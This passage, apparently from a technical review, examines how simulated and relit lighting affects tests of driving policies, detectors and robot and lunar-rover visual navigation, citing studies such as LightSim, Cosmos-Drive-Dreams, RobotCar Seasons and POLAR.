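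Changing to a city setting and changing to night each reduced success by 31%, but together they reduced it by 28.6%. If the effects were independent, the combined loss would have been 52%, since 0.69 × 0.69 leaves 48% of the original success. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that city lighting restores some of the edges that darkness hides. By contrast, changing from spring to summer and from day to night together reduced success by 81%.

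Differences between the recordings may explain part of this. One policy, trained on dry summer days in the countryside, succeeded in 60.6% of city drives on a dry day, 80.7% in rain and 84.8% at night. Rain and darkness are unlikely to have made the city easier, so the dry daytime footage probably contains harder roads. An 85% loss between autumn and spring is also hard to attribute to season alone, because it is much larger than the losses for most other seasonal changes.

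The largest differences were between policies that took their input from foundation models and policies that learned everything from the driving footage. Foundation models are large networks that have already learned general visual features from very large image collections. The table shows average success after one, two or three changes, and the approximate computing time per decision.

| Policy | One change | Two changes | Three changes | Time (ms) |
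|---|---|---|---|---|
| With BLIP-2 features | 89.0% | 87.6% | 89.8% | 2,355 |
| With CLIP features | 86.9% | 84.8% | 89.2% | 67 |
| With DINO features | 86.2% | 81.9% | 85.3% | 40 |
| Transformer, driving footage only | 63.3% | 56.3% | 49.4% | 17 |
| Convolutional network, driving footage only | 40.9% | 40.7% | 39.2% | 7 |

All three policies using foundation-model features were above 85% with three changes, although two of them were slightly below that with two changes. Each column averages a different set of conditions, and those with three changes may have included easier roads, so the increase doesn't show that a third change helps.

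Computing time restricts which of these policies a car could use. A camera at 30 frames per second delivers an image every 33 milliseconds, so even the DINO policy would skip some frames on the hardware in the study. With BLIP-2, a car at 50 km/h would travel 33 m before it responded to an image. Because a simulator can pause while the network computes, a success rate of 90% in VISTA does not show that the policy could drive a real car at 50 km/h.

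The choice of training data affected success rates without adding computing time. Among small transformers trained on five recordings each, the one trained on snowy winter days succeeded in 98% of drives after a single change, compared with 65% for the one trained on dry summer days. After two changes they were almost equal, at 49% and 50%. Mallak and Maalouf conclude that training in winter conditions makes a policy less sensitive to single changes. VISTA cannot show the same recorded street without snow, so the effect of the snow can't be separated from that of the roads.

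## Changing the lighting of recorded drives

Relighting can change the sun's position in a recorded drive while keeping the street, traffic and labels. A tester who recorded a junction at noon could use it to test a detector on the same van, sign and pedestrian with the sun 6° above the horizon and straight ahead. VISTA can move the camera through a recorded street but cannot change the sun's position.

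Inverse rendering changes the lighting of a recorded drive by estimating the scene's shapes, surface colours and light from the recording, then rendering the scene again under a different sky. Alternatively, a generative model trained on many hours of street video can produce a new video with the same layout but different lighting.

### Rebuilding the street

In *Neural Lighting Simulation for Urban Scenes*, Pun, Sun and colleagues (2023) describe LightSim, an inverse-rendering system from the self-driving company Waabi. They tested it mainly on PandaSet, a public set of 103 8-second recordings from six cameras and a lidar.

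LightSim first recovers the scene's geometry by training a neural network to give, for any point in space, the distance to the nearest surface and that surface's colour. Training adjusts the network until its rendered views match the camera images and its depths match the lidar. LightSim then converts the surfaces into a mesh of triangles, with separate models for moving vehicles. It takes the shine of each surface from preset materials, so it does not learn how glossy a particular road is.

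Sparse lidar data leaves holes in the mesh and creates false triangular shadows, as happened with nuScenes, whose lidar has 32 beams compared with 64 in PandaSet. A later processing step removed many of the false shadows, but some relit images still had black holes, which a detector could mistake for objects.

### Estimating the original light

The program also needs information about the light during the recording to distinguish a shadow from dark asphalt. The time and place give the sun's position, but not its brightness or the cloud cover. The cameras capture only part of the sky, and their pixels usually saturate where the sun appears.

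Hold-Geoffroy, Sunkavalli and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Outdoor Illumination Estimation*, trained a network to estimate outdoor light from a single photograph. They fitted the Hošek-Wilkie sky formula to 38,814 outdoor panoramas to get the sun position and turbidity (haziness) for each. They cropped seven ordinary photographs from each panorama and trained the network to predict those values from each photograph. In 80% of test images, the estimated sun was within 45° of the correct position.

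That is far too coarse for a glare test. The network also divides the sky into only five bands of elevation. If the bands are equally wide, each covers 18°, so a sun at 2° and one at 16° fall in the same band. The network tends to predict clear skies too, partly because the formula fits overcast skies poorly.

LightSim joins the six camera images into a panorama, fills in the missing sky with one network, and uses another to estimate the full brightness of the sun and sky. From the images alone, its average error in the sun's direction was 20°, compared with 70° for an earlier single-image method. Adding GPS position and time reduced the error to 3.8°. When the sun is 10° above the horizon, a pedestrian's shadow is almost 10 m long, so a 3.8° error in compass direction moves the shadow's tip by about 0.6 m, and a 20° error moves it by more than 3 m.

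GPS does not help estimate the sun's brightness. Pun and colleagues found that errors in this estimate made some new shadows lighter or darker than those in the original images.

### Removing old shadows and adding new ones

LightSim renders the mesh twice under each sky, once with shadows and once without, and divides the first image by the second. In the earlier example, where the sun supplies 80 units of light and the sky 20, the resulting shadow map is 1 in the sun and 0.2 in the shade.

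In principle, dividing the photograph by the old map removes the old shadows, and multiplying it by the new map adds the new ones. Shaded asphalt with a pixel value of 2 becomes 10, and newly shaded asphalt drops from 10 to 2. But if the old map is misaligned by 0.6 m, a strip of the old shadow stays dark, and a strip of sunlit asphalt along the shadow's opposite edge rises from 10 to 50.

LightSim therefore gives both maps to a network, along with the original photograph, the depth and orientation of each surface, and both skies. The network produces the final image and can correct some of these errors. No real photographs show the same traffic under two different skies, so Pun and colleagues trained the network on renderings of the rebuilt streets. Some training pairs are two renderings of the same street under different skies. In others, the input is a rendering under a different sky and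 the target is the real photograph, which teaches the network to produce realistic images.

The main failure is that shadows from the original recording remain, as in the textures made from photographs described earlier. The first step stores much of the shadow as surface colour, so the renderings used for training contain the shadow under every sky, and the network cannot learn to remove it completely. The problem is worst in recordings made in bright sun, so a cloudy recording is probably a better starting point for a low-sun test.

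LightSim also has difficulty removing lens flare from a recording or changing areas that glare has saturated. It models only light from the sun and sky, so it cannot turn on street lamps or headlamps for a night test.

### LightSim's results

Pun and colleagues measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images, with lower scores being better. They relit 15 scenes under 23 skies, 20 of which they had also used in training. LightSim scored 87.1. Colour transfer, which only matches an image's overall colours to another's, scored slightly better at 85.4, although it cannot add new shadows.

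In a separate test on one recording, removing the shadow maps from LightSim improved its FID score from 55.4 to 49.8, even though shadows went missing. The real images used for comparison did not include the new lighting, so images that had changed less scored better. A good FID score is therefore not evidence that the shadows are correct.

The team also tested whether training on relit images improves a detector. They trained BEVFormer, which finds vehicles in camera images, on 68 city recordings, with and without relit copies, then tested it on 35 suburban recordings.

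| Images added to the real ones | Mean average precision (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 32.1 |
| Ordinary colour changes | 33.8 |
| Self-OSR (relighting from one image) | 30.3 |
| EPE (realism filter on renderings) | 32.5 |
| Colour transfer | 35.1 |
| LightSim | 36.6 |

Colour transfer achieved two-thirds of LightSim's gain even though it does not move shadows. The remaining 1.5 points may be partly due to chance, because each version appears to have been trained only once. One of the three skies used for relighting came from a recording in the test set, so the test lighting was not entirely new to the detector.

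The result supports using relit images for training. Using them for testing requires evidence that a detector fails on the same scenes in relit and real images. Pun and colleagues could not check this because they had no real recordings of their scenes under the simulated lighting.

### Generating the new light

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images or video. To create a new video, it starts with random noise and removes it step by step, guided by inputs such as a text description or a depth map.

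*DiffusionRenderer* (Liang, Gojcic and colleagues, 2025), a project led by NVIDIA, keeps the structure of inverse rendering but replaces its calculations with two diffusion models. The first estimates the depth, orientation, colour, roughness and metallic shine of every pixel in a video. The second generates the relit video from these estimates and a picture of the new sky, without tracing any light.

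On synthetic scenes with several objects, its relit images had a typical error of about 15 brightness levels out of 255, compared with 23 for an earlier method, Neural Gaffer. These scenes show objects on a flat surface, so the figures do not measure accuracy on a street. The maps also cover only what is in the camera's view. When a low sun is behind the car, buildings outside the picture can cast shadows on the road ahead, and the model has to generate those shadows without data on the buildings. LightSim's mesh can include such buildings because the lidar scans all around the car.

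NVIDIA's Cosmos-Drive models depend less on the original images. In *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (Ren, Lu and colleagues, 2025), software draws the lanes, signs, traffic lights and boxes around vehicles as a simple video from the car's viewpoint. A version of the Cosmos Transfer model then turns this into a realistic video that follows a text description. A language model rewrites the description for seven conditions: morning, golden hour, night, sun, rain, snow and fog. The golden hour description includes long shadows but doesn't specify a sun angle.

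Ren and colleagues added the generated videos to 2,000 real training clips and tested a lane detector on separate real clips. The table gives the F1 score, which penalizes both missed lanes and false detections, for the better of two mixing ratios. The image filters add simple artificial rain, fog and darkness.

| Test clips | Real training clips only | With image filters | With generated videos |
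|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.532 | 0.548 | 0.566 |
| Rain | 0.458 | 0.483 | 0.506 |
| Fog | 0.524 | 0.551 | 0.573 |
| Night | 0.547 | 0.563 | 0.581 |

The simple filters produced about half the gain in every row. NVIDIA made these measurements on its own recordings. On the public Waymo Open Dataset, the night score rose from 0.402 to 0.455, but the whole validation set had only 144 clips. The study has no separate score for golden hour, so it doesn't show whether the generated low sun helped.

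A world model generates how a scene looks and changes over time. Ren and colleagues also write that the British company Wayve improved the coverage and robustness of its driving world model, GAIA-2, by training it on 14,000 hours of video. They give no measurements of GAIA-2's lighting to support this.

### Sun angle, labels and shadows

Some generative models accept a numerical sun angle. *Solar Altitude Guided Scene Illumination* (Doğan, Hoh and colleagues, 2025) calculated the sun's elevation for nuScenes images from their time and place, then trained a small network to guide an image generator with that number. As the elevation changed, noise in the generated images changed in the same direction as in real ones. The scale uses three of its four intervals for elevations below −2° and one for everything higher. This suits twilight, but leaves little room to distinguish a sun at 6° from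 one at 12°. A glare test also needs control of the sun's compass direction, which the model does not provide.

| System | Control over the light | What it keeps from the recording | How it makes shadows |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightSim | Sky image with the sun at a chosen angle | Street and traffic | Renders them, then adjusts them with a network |
| DiffusionRenderer | Sky image with the sun at a chosen angle | Visible shapes and materials | Generates them from learned patterns |
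| Cosmos-Drive | Text | Mapped objects, boxes and camera path | Generates them from learned patterns |
| Doğan and colleagues | Sun elevation | General look of the camera images | Generates them from learned patterns |

LightSim has the strongest design for testing the effect of lighting alone, because it bases shadows on a stated sun position and keeps the street the same. DiffusionRenderer comes close, but Liang and colleagues report that it can slightly change colours and textures. Such changes could matter for a distant traffic light, though they hardly matter on a wall.

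Cosmos-Drive keeps a van's position but may change its colour between the noon and evening versions, so a change in the detector's score could come from the van's colour rather than the lighting. If Cosmos-Drive fails to draw a distant pedestrian, the labels still include that pedestrian, and the test counts the detector's correct answer as a miss. Cosmos-Drive is more useful for producing varied training data or searching broadly for failures that engineers then check by other means.

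### Checking relit images

Automatic filters catch obvious faults. Ren and colleagues used a video-analysis model to look for vanishing objects, distorted shapes and flicker, and discarded 3% of the generated clips. The model's instructions do not mention shadows or the sun. The scoring guide in *WorldLens* (2025), a benchmark for driving world models, lists impossible shadows among the faults that earn the lowest grade for physical plausibility. But viewers are unlikely to notice that a convincing shadow belongs to a sun at 12° instead of 6°.

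Re-detection checks whether the original labels still fit the relit image by running a detector on it and comparing the detector's boxes with the labels. If the detector finds a labeled pedestrian, that label is probably still valid. If it does not, the pedestrian may have disappeared or may simply be hard to see, so a person has to look at the image. Discarding every such image automatically would remove the hardest cases and make the system under test look safer than it is. A tester can also compare depth estimated from the relit image with the recorded lidar. If they still match at the pedestrian's position, the pedestrian's shape is probably still there.

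Shadows in a relit video need a separate check. *WMEval* (2026), a benchmark for interactive world models, finds the shadows of several objects in a video, estimates the sun direction from each, and measures how much these directions disagree. It uses walking scenes with a fixed sun, but the method could apply to a street. The tester also has to compare the estimated direction with the requested one, because shadows can be consistent with each other and still be wrong. For example, if the tester asks for a sun in the south-west, all shadows should point north-east, but a video in which they all point east would also have no disagreement.

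The lighting consistency score in *MBench* (2026) compares colour and brightness when the camera returns to a place, so a video with steady light from the wrong direction could score well. *Shedding Light* (2026) tests lighting accuracy more directly. It asks image-editing models to add a light probe, an object that shows where light comes from, to a photograph, and compares the result with a real probe in the same place. It concludes that current models favour a plausible look over physical correctness. The photographs show indoor scenes, but the finding is a reason to measure shadows in generated street scenes.

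The most convincing check uses two recordings of the same street, one with a high sun and one with a low sun. A tester could relight the first to match the sun position in the second, run the detector on the relit and real low-sun recordings, and compare its results on signs, markings and other fixed objects. Pun and colleagues call for repeated drives along the same route to provide such pairs for training and to help separate surface colour from light. Song used repeated flights over one area to check the recovered albedo, which should stay the same at every hour.

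A simulator can supply exact pairs of images showing the same scene under different conditions. *ReLumix* (2025) replayed 75 CARLA drives under ten conditions each, with every vehicle following the same path, to produce more than 1.1 million images for training and testing relighting methods. However, a method that matches these images perfectly has learned CARLA's lighting, including any errors in its sun and sky.

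### Rare light in the training data

A generator learns what low sun looks like from recordings that contain it. By the earlier estimate, the sun is low and straight ahead in 0.28% of daytime driving. At that rate, the 20,000 hours of video used to adapt Cosmos for driving would contain about 56 hours of it, and the 750 hours with detailed labels would contain about two. The true figures may be higher because NVIDIA selected its clips partly by illumination, but the low-sun footage still has to cover every kind of street, cloud and road surface.

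Testers use generative models because real recordings of low sun are scarce, but that scarcity may also make the models least accurate in low sun. A model might produce a milder, more familiar sunset, so a detector that passes the test could still fail outdoors. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that generative models often struggle with conditions that are rare in their training data.

The same scarcity can hide the error, because a generator can score well on average while its low-sun images remain almost untested. Doğan and colleagues found little twilight and no sunrise in nuScenes. Its validation set had no twilight, so they could not compare their generated twilight with real images. *VehDyn* (2026) notes that most benchmarks for driving world models use real recordings, in which nobody controls the physical conditions.

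Physically rendered training images can fill part of the gap, because a programmer can put the sun anywhere. Liang and colleagues trained a model on 150,000 rendered videos with varied lighting. When trained only on rendered videos, the model handled complex shapes such as trees poorly, and adding real videos improved it. For a low-sun test, engineers would also need to record some drives into the sun and keep part of that footage out of training, so they can compare the generated glare with real glare from their own camera.

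## Robot navigation under changing light

A robot that works out its position with a camera has to match its current image to a map made earlier, often under different light. It can therefore get lost in light that would suit a pedestrian detector, which needs only the current image.

Most of these robots store features, which are small, distinctive spots such as the corner of a window, along with a list of numbers describing the pattern of brightness around each one. The robot looks for the same features in its current image and accepts the position that fits most of the matches. The matches that fit are called inliers, and with too few of them the robot cannot determine its position.

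A change in light can make a match fail even if nothing in the scene has moved. If a rock is lit from the left in the morning and from the right in the afternoon, its bright and dark sides swap and the stored description no longer fits. Shadows also create features that aren't part of any object. On the winter street described earlier, the tip of a 1.7 m post's shadow moves at least 8 m between 15:30 and 16:00, so a robot that stored it as a landmark would soon look for it in the wrong place. The shadow tips of equally tall posts move by the same amount in the same direction, so there can be enough consistent wrong matches for the robot to reject the correct ones.

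### Mapping at one time and localising at another

In *Benchmarking 6DOF Outdoor Visual Localization in Changing Conditions*, Toft, Sattler and colleagues (2017) built maps from images taken under one condition, then tried to work out where images taken under others were captured. The score is the share of images for which the estimated camera position and orientation are within a set distance and angle of the true ones. The three limits are 0.25 m and 2°, 0.5 m and 5°, and 5 m and 10°. An estimate must meet both parts of a limit, so one that is off by 0.2 m and 3° fails the first and passes the second.

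The RobotCar Seasons dataset comes from repeated drives along a 10 km route in Oxford. The map uses 20,862 images from an overcast November drive, and the 11,934 test images come from nine other drives. The table shows the percentage of test images that Active Search, a method that matches image features to a 3D map, located within each error limit.

| Condition | 0.25 m, 2° | 0.5 m, 5° | 5 m, 10° |
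|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 51.3 | 79.8 | 96.9 |
| Snow | 36.6 | 72.2 | 93.7 |
| Overcast, summer | 24.8 | 63.9 | 95.5 |
| Direct sun | 25.0 | 46.5 | 69.1 |
| Night with rain | 1.4 | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| Night | 0.5 | 1.1 | 3.4 |

Scores were highest in rain, although rain usually makes detection harder. This is probably because a rainy day has the same soft light as the overcast day used for the map. Direct sun was the worst daytime condition at the two looser limits, and Toft and colleagues found overexposed images in that drive. Scores were slightly lower on the dry night than on the wet one because the camera used a longer exposure, which blurred the images.

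The Aachen Day-Night dataset has a map built from 4,328 daytime photographs of the old city, along with 824 daytime and 98 night test photographs. Active Search placed 96.6% of the daytime test photographs within 5 m and 10° of the true camera position and orientation, but only 43.9% of the night ones. Another method received the relevant map photographs in advance and still failed completely on about 20% of the night images, so the features caused these failures, not the search through a large map.

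Matching software could not determine the true positions of the night photographs, so the team marked 10 to 30 points in each by hand. This left an uncertainty of about 36 cm and 1°, so the two stricter error limits are looser for night images. For RobotCar, the team aligned lidar scans, which do not depend on daylight.

A moving robot can estimate its position from a sequence of images rather than a single one. On the RobotCar night drives, Active Search placed 4.3% of single images within 5 m and 10° of their true position and orientation. Combining images from a sequence, using the car's motion estimated from its cameras, raised this to 22.9%. Also limiting the search to the right part of the map raised it to 42.2%.

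### Place recognition in 2025 and 2026

Many newer studies test place recognition, in which the robot only has to find a map image taken nearby. *EmbodiedPlace* (2025) counts a result as correct if the image was taken within 25 m of the robot, which is enough to narrow down the robot's location but far too coarse for steering.

Nordland, a common test of seasonal change, uses video from a train that travelled the same 729 km Norwegian route in four seasons. Researchers usually take 27,592 images per season, which would be about 26 m apart if spread over the whole route. *DisPlace* (2026) gives a spacing of 2.5 m, but the images would then cover only 69 km. The spacing matters because *AdaptVPR* (2026) accepts a match within ten images of the correct one, which could be up to 260 m away at the wider spacing. It also has a stricter version of the test that allows an error of only one image.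 In *Region Matters* (2026), that version matches 2,760 summer images with the full winter sequence.

Models that perform about equally well on the Nordland dataset can differ widely in poor light. In *Flexible and Efficient Spatio-Temporal Transformer for Sequential Visual Place Recognition* (2025), three models that compare short image sequences reached near-perfect recall on Nordland. The paper calls the dataset easy because the light differs little between the map and test images. The images were also all taken from a train on the same track. On a harder set of Oxford drives, with poor light, rain and some streets absent from training, the paper's own model beat SeqVLAD, one of the other two, by about 20%.

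Recognizing places on natural terrain is difficult even when the light stays the same. *Evaluation of Front-End Feature Matching for Lunar Visual SLAM* (Casadesus Vila and Gao, 2026) tested DINOv2, a large pretrained image model, on a recording from the slopes of Etna. When the camera returned to a place, the model's best match was within 5 m of the true location in only 36% of cases. One false match, 70 m from the true location, scored almost as high as a correct one. Many slopes look alike, and the camera often returned facing a different direction. A test of changing light on such terrain therefore needs a baseline score under unchanged light.

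### Retracing a taught route

In visual teach-and-repeat, a person drives the robot along a route once while it builds a map, and the robot then retraces the route by itself. Between matches with the map, it relies on visual odometry, which estimates motion by comparing consecutive images. Those images are taken in the same light, so odometry can guide the robot over short stretches without a match, but its errors grow with distance.

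One way to cope with changing light is to store several experiences of the route. If the robot learned the route at noon and repeats it every hour, it can match its 18:00 images to those from 17:00, which connect to earlier ones. A research group at the University of Toronto used this method with SURF, a hand-designed type of image feature. Its robot repeated one path every hour for 30 hours in 2016, and a second path 136 times between January and May 2017. However, the robot has to drive often enough to record each stage of the change. If it stays parked from noon to midnight, it has no images to connect the two.

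Gridseth and Barfoot (2021), in *Keeping an Eye on Things*, used those recordings to train a network to find features that can still be matched after such changes. The robot could then match its images directly to a single daytime map. They tested it on four routes, and the table shows the results. An image with fewer than six inliers counted as a localisation failure, and the robot then drove on odometry until matching recovered.

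| Route | Length | Repeats | Total distance | Failures | Distance on odometry alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to a training path | 265 m | 40 | 10.9 km | 3 | 0.4 m |
| Partly new areas | 760 m | 26 | 20.6 km | 364 | 29.2 m |
| New field | 275 m | 7 | 2.2 km | 11 | 2.0 m |
| New car park | 220 m | 7 | 1.8 km | 0 | 0 m |

The robot completed every repeat without human help. On the first route, which it drove between 3:00 and 22:30, its typical distance from the taught path was 5 cm. There is no such measurement for the other routes. On the second route, the robot once turned too sharply and strayed about 1.5 m from the path before recovering. The number of inliers was lowest in the dark and also dropped at sunrise and sunset when the sun caused lens flare.

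SURF features failed to localise from the start in 11 of the repeats on the second route. This shows the advantage of learned features with a single map. Gridseth and Barfoot did not run stored experiences alongside them, so the result does not show an advantage over that method. The network also needed the old recordings for training, so repeated driving was still necessary, but at an earlier stage. The extra computation limited the robot to 0.8 m/s.

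The robot repeated each route within days of learning it, so the drives tested changes in time of day but not in season. To test seasonal change, Gridseth and Barfoot compared recordings made between January and May. When they matched images from 3 May to a map from 31 January, the features from their network gave a median of 154 inliers, compared with 39 or fewer for three other types of learned feature. They acknowledge that the comparison favours their network, because it had been trained on other drives along the same path. A bright, snowy day in February was the hardest to match.

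Another option is to update the map on every repeat. Halodová, Dvořáková and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive and adaptive maps for long-term visual navigation in changing environments*, compared ways of doing this over three months of outdoor driving. Replacing the whole map each time keeps it current, but every small position error becomes part of the next map. If each replacement shifted the route by 1 cm in the same direction, the route would be 1 m off after 100 repeats. A more gradual method scores each feature, raising the score when the robot matches it correctly and lowering it when it does not, then replaces only the few features with the lowest scores.

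The best results came from methods that predicted which features would be visible at a given time. One of them fits repeating cycles to the record of when each feature was matched. For example, if the robot can match the corner of a wall only when the morning sun lights it, the method uses that corner in the morning and ignores it later. This approach suits the sun's daily movement better than irregular changes such as passing clouds.

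### Drones and walking robots

There is less evidence for robots without wheels. In *Learning Camera Performance Models for Active Multi-Camera Visual Teach and Repeat* (2021), the four-legged robot ANYmal retraced a 45 m outdoor path three times. On the fourth run, changing light disrupted its feature tracking and it had to stop. Four runs are too few to estimate a failure rate.

*UAV Visual Teach and Repeat Using Only Semantic Object Features* (2018) tested a drone that used whole objects as landmarks instead of small features. The researchers taught it a route indoors, then turned off the ceiling lights and switched on two spot lamps. It completed the route slightly faster than before. Removing five objects and moving eight others slowed it by an average of 4 seconds, or less than 10%. Recognisable objects may make more stable landmarks when the light changes, but the test did not include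 a moving sun or a comparison with small features.

### The lunar south pole

At the Moon's south pole the sun is about 1.5° above the horizon, as Hansen, Wong and Fong (2024) note in *The POLAR Traverse Dataset*. At that angle, a rock 30 cm high casts an 11 m shadow on level ground. A rock face turned towards the sun receives 38 times as much direct light as the flat soil beside it, compared with about six times when the sun is at 10°.

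The Moon has no air to scatter sunlight into shadows, so shaded ground is lit mainly by sunlight reflected from nearby slopes and, at times, from the Earth. The landing simulation in *Vision-Guided Optic Flow Navigation for Small Lunar Missions* (2025) leaves out both sources, which the paper notes may matter near the poles. The simulation therefore cannot show whether a camera with a long exposure could see into a shadow.

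### The Hapke model

Lunar soil also reflects light differently from a road. It is brightest when the sun is directly behind the camera, which planetary scientists call the opposition effect. The main cause is that each grain then hides its own shadow from the viewer. Bruce Hapke published a reflectance model for such soil in 1981. In the BRDF notation used earlier, it is

f = w / [4π × (cos θ_i + cos θ_o)] × {[1 + B(g)] × p(g) + H(cos θ_i) × H(cos θ_o) − 1}

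Here w is the fraction of light that a single grain scatters rather than absorbs, and g is the angle at the surface between the directions to the sun and to the camera. The function p gives the share of light that a grain sends in each direction, and the H terms add light that has scattered more than once. The opposition effect comes from

B(g) = B₀ / [1 + tan(g/2)/h]

where B₀ sets the strength of the effect and h its width. With B₀ = 1 and h = 0.05, B falls from 1 when the sun is directly behind the camera to 0.5 when g is 5.7°.

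Suppose that the sun is 1.5° high, the camera looks down at 1.5°, and the grains scatter light equally in all directions, with a w of 0.2. The soil is then twice as bright with the sun directly behind the camera as with the sun directly ahead. The dry asphalt in the earlier example was instead brighter when the camera faced the sun. A recoloured road material would therefore put the bright ground on the wrong side of a lunar scene. Detail is also harder to see in the bright soil, because a camera facing away from the sun captures few of the small shadows that reveal rocks and craters.

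### NASA's POLAR photographs and their simulated copies

NASA made the POLAR photographs because few real images exist from the ground near the lunar poles. *POLAR-Sim* (Chen, Negrut and colleagues, 2023) describes about 2,600 stereo pairs of 13 scenes. The scenes are set in a sandbox with rocks and pits, covered with regolith simulant, a powder made to resemble lunar soil. A low spotlight represents the sun from several compass directions, and exposures range from 32 to 2,048 milliseconds.

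Chen and colleagues labelled about 23,000 rocks and shadows in the photographs and rebuilt the scenes from NASA's laser scans. They then rendered the scenes with the same lights and camera positions in Chrono, the simulator described in *A physics-based sensor simulation environment for lunar ground operations*. One set of renders used the Hapke model, and the other used the Principled model, a general-purpose BRDF from film production. They trained a rock detector on the photographs and on each set of renders, and tested each detector on all three kinds of image. The table gives average precision.

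| Training images | Photographs | Principled renderings | Hapke renderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0.987 | 0.682 | 0.580 |
| Principled renderings | 0.662 | 0.893 | 0.813 |
| Hapke renderings | 0.582 | 0.887 | 0.887 |

The Hapke model, which was designed for the Moon, matched the photographs less closely than the film model did. Chen and colleagues suggest that the simulant lacks the fine, porous structure of lunar soil, so its opposition effect is weaker. They also mention light scattered by the air, but a few metres of clean air scatter almost no light, and reflections from the room are a more likely cause. They set the materials by eye to match the photographs, which may have worked better for one model than the other. The sandbox test therefore cannot settle whether the Hapke model is wrong for the Moon.

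The two kinds of rendering resembled each other much more than they resembled the photographs. A detector trained on Principled renderings scored 0.813 on Hapke renderings but 0.662 on photographs, so most of the gap must come from faults the renderings share. Chen and colleagues list low contrast, missing lens flare and highlights, and rocks in slightly wrong positions. Misplaced rocks lower a detector's score even if the simulated light is perfect.

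### Matching features on lunar soil

Hansen and colleagues added movement by placing a stereo camera at 11 positions, 1 m apart, along a bed of simulant lit from 2° to 3° above the ground. They took pictures at 15 exposure times. Standard software for reconstructing camera positions from photographs failed until they supplied approximate positions, and it needed much more adjustment when the camera faced the light. The setup is unrealistic in two ways. The lamp is close, so the light weakens along the bed as sunlight would not, and the camera stood still for each picture, so none has motion blur.

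Casadesus Vila and Gao used some of these images to check whether simulation leads to the right choice of matching method. They compared SIFT, a classical feature, with SuperPoint, a learned feature paired with LightGlue, a learned matcher. Each method estimated how far the camera had turned between two images. Scores range from 0 to 100, and errors above 5° earn no credit.

| Images | SIFT | SuperPoint with LightGlue |
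|---|---|---|
| Simulated, sun at 15° | 79.5 | 88.8 |
| Simulated, sun at 45° | 89.7 | 89.7 |
| Test bed of Hansen and colleagues | 47.3 | 97.5 |
| Luxembourg test bed, ceiling lights | 31.6 | 55.2 |
| Etna | 65.0 | 74.8 |

The simulated images show little or no difference, while the gap on the first test bed is 50 points. When the score also included the direction of travel, SIFT was ahead on four of the five simulated datasets, so a team relying on simulation could have chosen the weaker method. Adding blur and lens flare to the simulated images did not reproduce SIFT's losses. The 50-point gap is based on only 38 image pairs, whose reference positions come partly from image matching. The scenes also differ in more than realism, so the comparison does not show which part of the simulation caused the discrepancy.

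In the Luxembourg test bed, a small rover drove the same path under ceiling lights and under a low spotlight, and SIFT worked better under the spotlight. It recovered the rotation to within 5° on nearly all image pairs under the spotlight, but on just over half under the ceiling lights. Visual odometry with SIFT completed the path under the spotlight but lost track after 2% of it under the ceiling lights. Slanting light gives bumps a bright and a dark side, which creates features on otherwise blank soil. SuperPoint worked under both types of lighting.

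However, having many matches does not guarantee accurate navigation. *BEVIO* (2026), a study of lunar driving by day and night, notes that matches on distant ground provide less information about the rover's movement than matches on nearby ground.

The simulator described in *MARE* (Castilla-Arquillo and Olivares-Mendez, 2026) lets researchers score sunlit and shaded ground separately. With the sun between 5° and 20°, its stereo cameras measured a distance for 90% to 93% of sunlit ground pixels and 80% to 85% of shaded ones. The result for shade depends on how much reflected light and sensor noise the simulator adds there, and the paper does not compare the simulated images with photographs. The share of sunlit pixels with a measured distance fell as the sun rose, which agrees with the Luxembourg results. When the sun is low, a rover's own shadow also causes a problem for visual odometry,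 which assumes a stationary scene, because the shadow moves with the rover.

All these lunar tests match images taken under the same light. A rover that returns to a place a week later has the harder task of matching images taken under different light. The polar sun circles the horizon once every 29.5 days, so the shadows turn by 85° in a week. The photographs by Hansen and colleagues could test this because they show the same ground from the same positions with the light at 20° and at 150° to the camera's direction. One set could serve as the map and the other as the rover's later view.

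## How simulated lighting differs from real outdoor light

Tests on simulated lunar images did little to show how far SIFT would fall behind on photographs, and a simulated street can mislead testers in the same way. The simulation can be too easy and hide real failures, or too hard and produce false alarms. The cause of an error in the simulated lighting often indicates which problem to expect.

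### Causes and the direction of their bias

| Cause | Effect on the image | Usual effect on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped or missing solar disc | Soft shadows, weak glare | Too easy |
| Uniform cloud | No sudden changes in brightness | Too easy |
| Approximated indirect light | Shade too bright or too dark | Either |
| Guessed materials | Wrong shine or colour | Either |
| Clean lens and windscreen | No veil of stray light | Too easy |
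| Ideal exposure | Few saturated or very dark frames | Too easy |

Suppose again that the sun sends 80 units of light to a road and the sky sends 20. If the sky image has lost the sun's disc and the tester raises the exposure to compensate, the shaded road looks as bright as the road that should be sunlit. A person in a van's shade is then five times too bright relative to the sunlit parts of the scene. Maquignaz produced milder versions of this error by clipping real skies in steps. The bias reverses for objects that a camera detects mainly by their shadows, such as a kerb of the same colour as the road.

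Under broken cloud, the light on the road can rise fivefold as a car drives out of a cloud's shadow, and the camera has to shorten its exposure. An evenly grey sky doesn't cause this sudden change. The sun is half a degree wide, so when it is overhead, a sharp cloud edge 1,000 m up casts a shadow edge about 9 m wide, which a car at 50 km/h crosses in 0.6 seconds.

Errors in simulated indirect light can make a test harder or easier. A simulator that leaves out light reflected by the ground makes people in the shade too dark, which makes the test harder. CARLA's saved sky settings exaggerated skylight, which made people in the shade too bright and the test easier.

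Guessing the properties of simulated materials can also make a test too easy or too hard. For example, a matt road surface makes a low-sun test too easy, while signs without a retroreflective material make a headlamp test too hard.

A simulated camera with a perfectly clean lens omits the glare that washed out the red traffic light in the earlier example. If its exposure also adjusts instantly, it misses the brief blindness at the end of a tunnel. *AutoDRIVE* (2022) describes a simulator of the same name for small research vehicles, which first projects the scene into an image, then imitates exposure, bloom, motion blur and film grain in post-processing. If the first image has already clipped the sun's brightness, the added bloom will be too weak.

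Most of these errors make low sun milder, so in a glare test they tend to add up instead of cancelling out.

### Path tracing and rasterisation

A path tracer estimates the solution to the rendering equation by following many random routes that light could take between the light sources and the camera. Rasterisation, which most games and many driving simulators use, is much faster. It projects each triangle of the scene onto the image and calculates its colour from a short list of lights. Rasterisation does not follow light from one surface to the next, so each effect that depends on other surfaces needs a separate technique.

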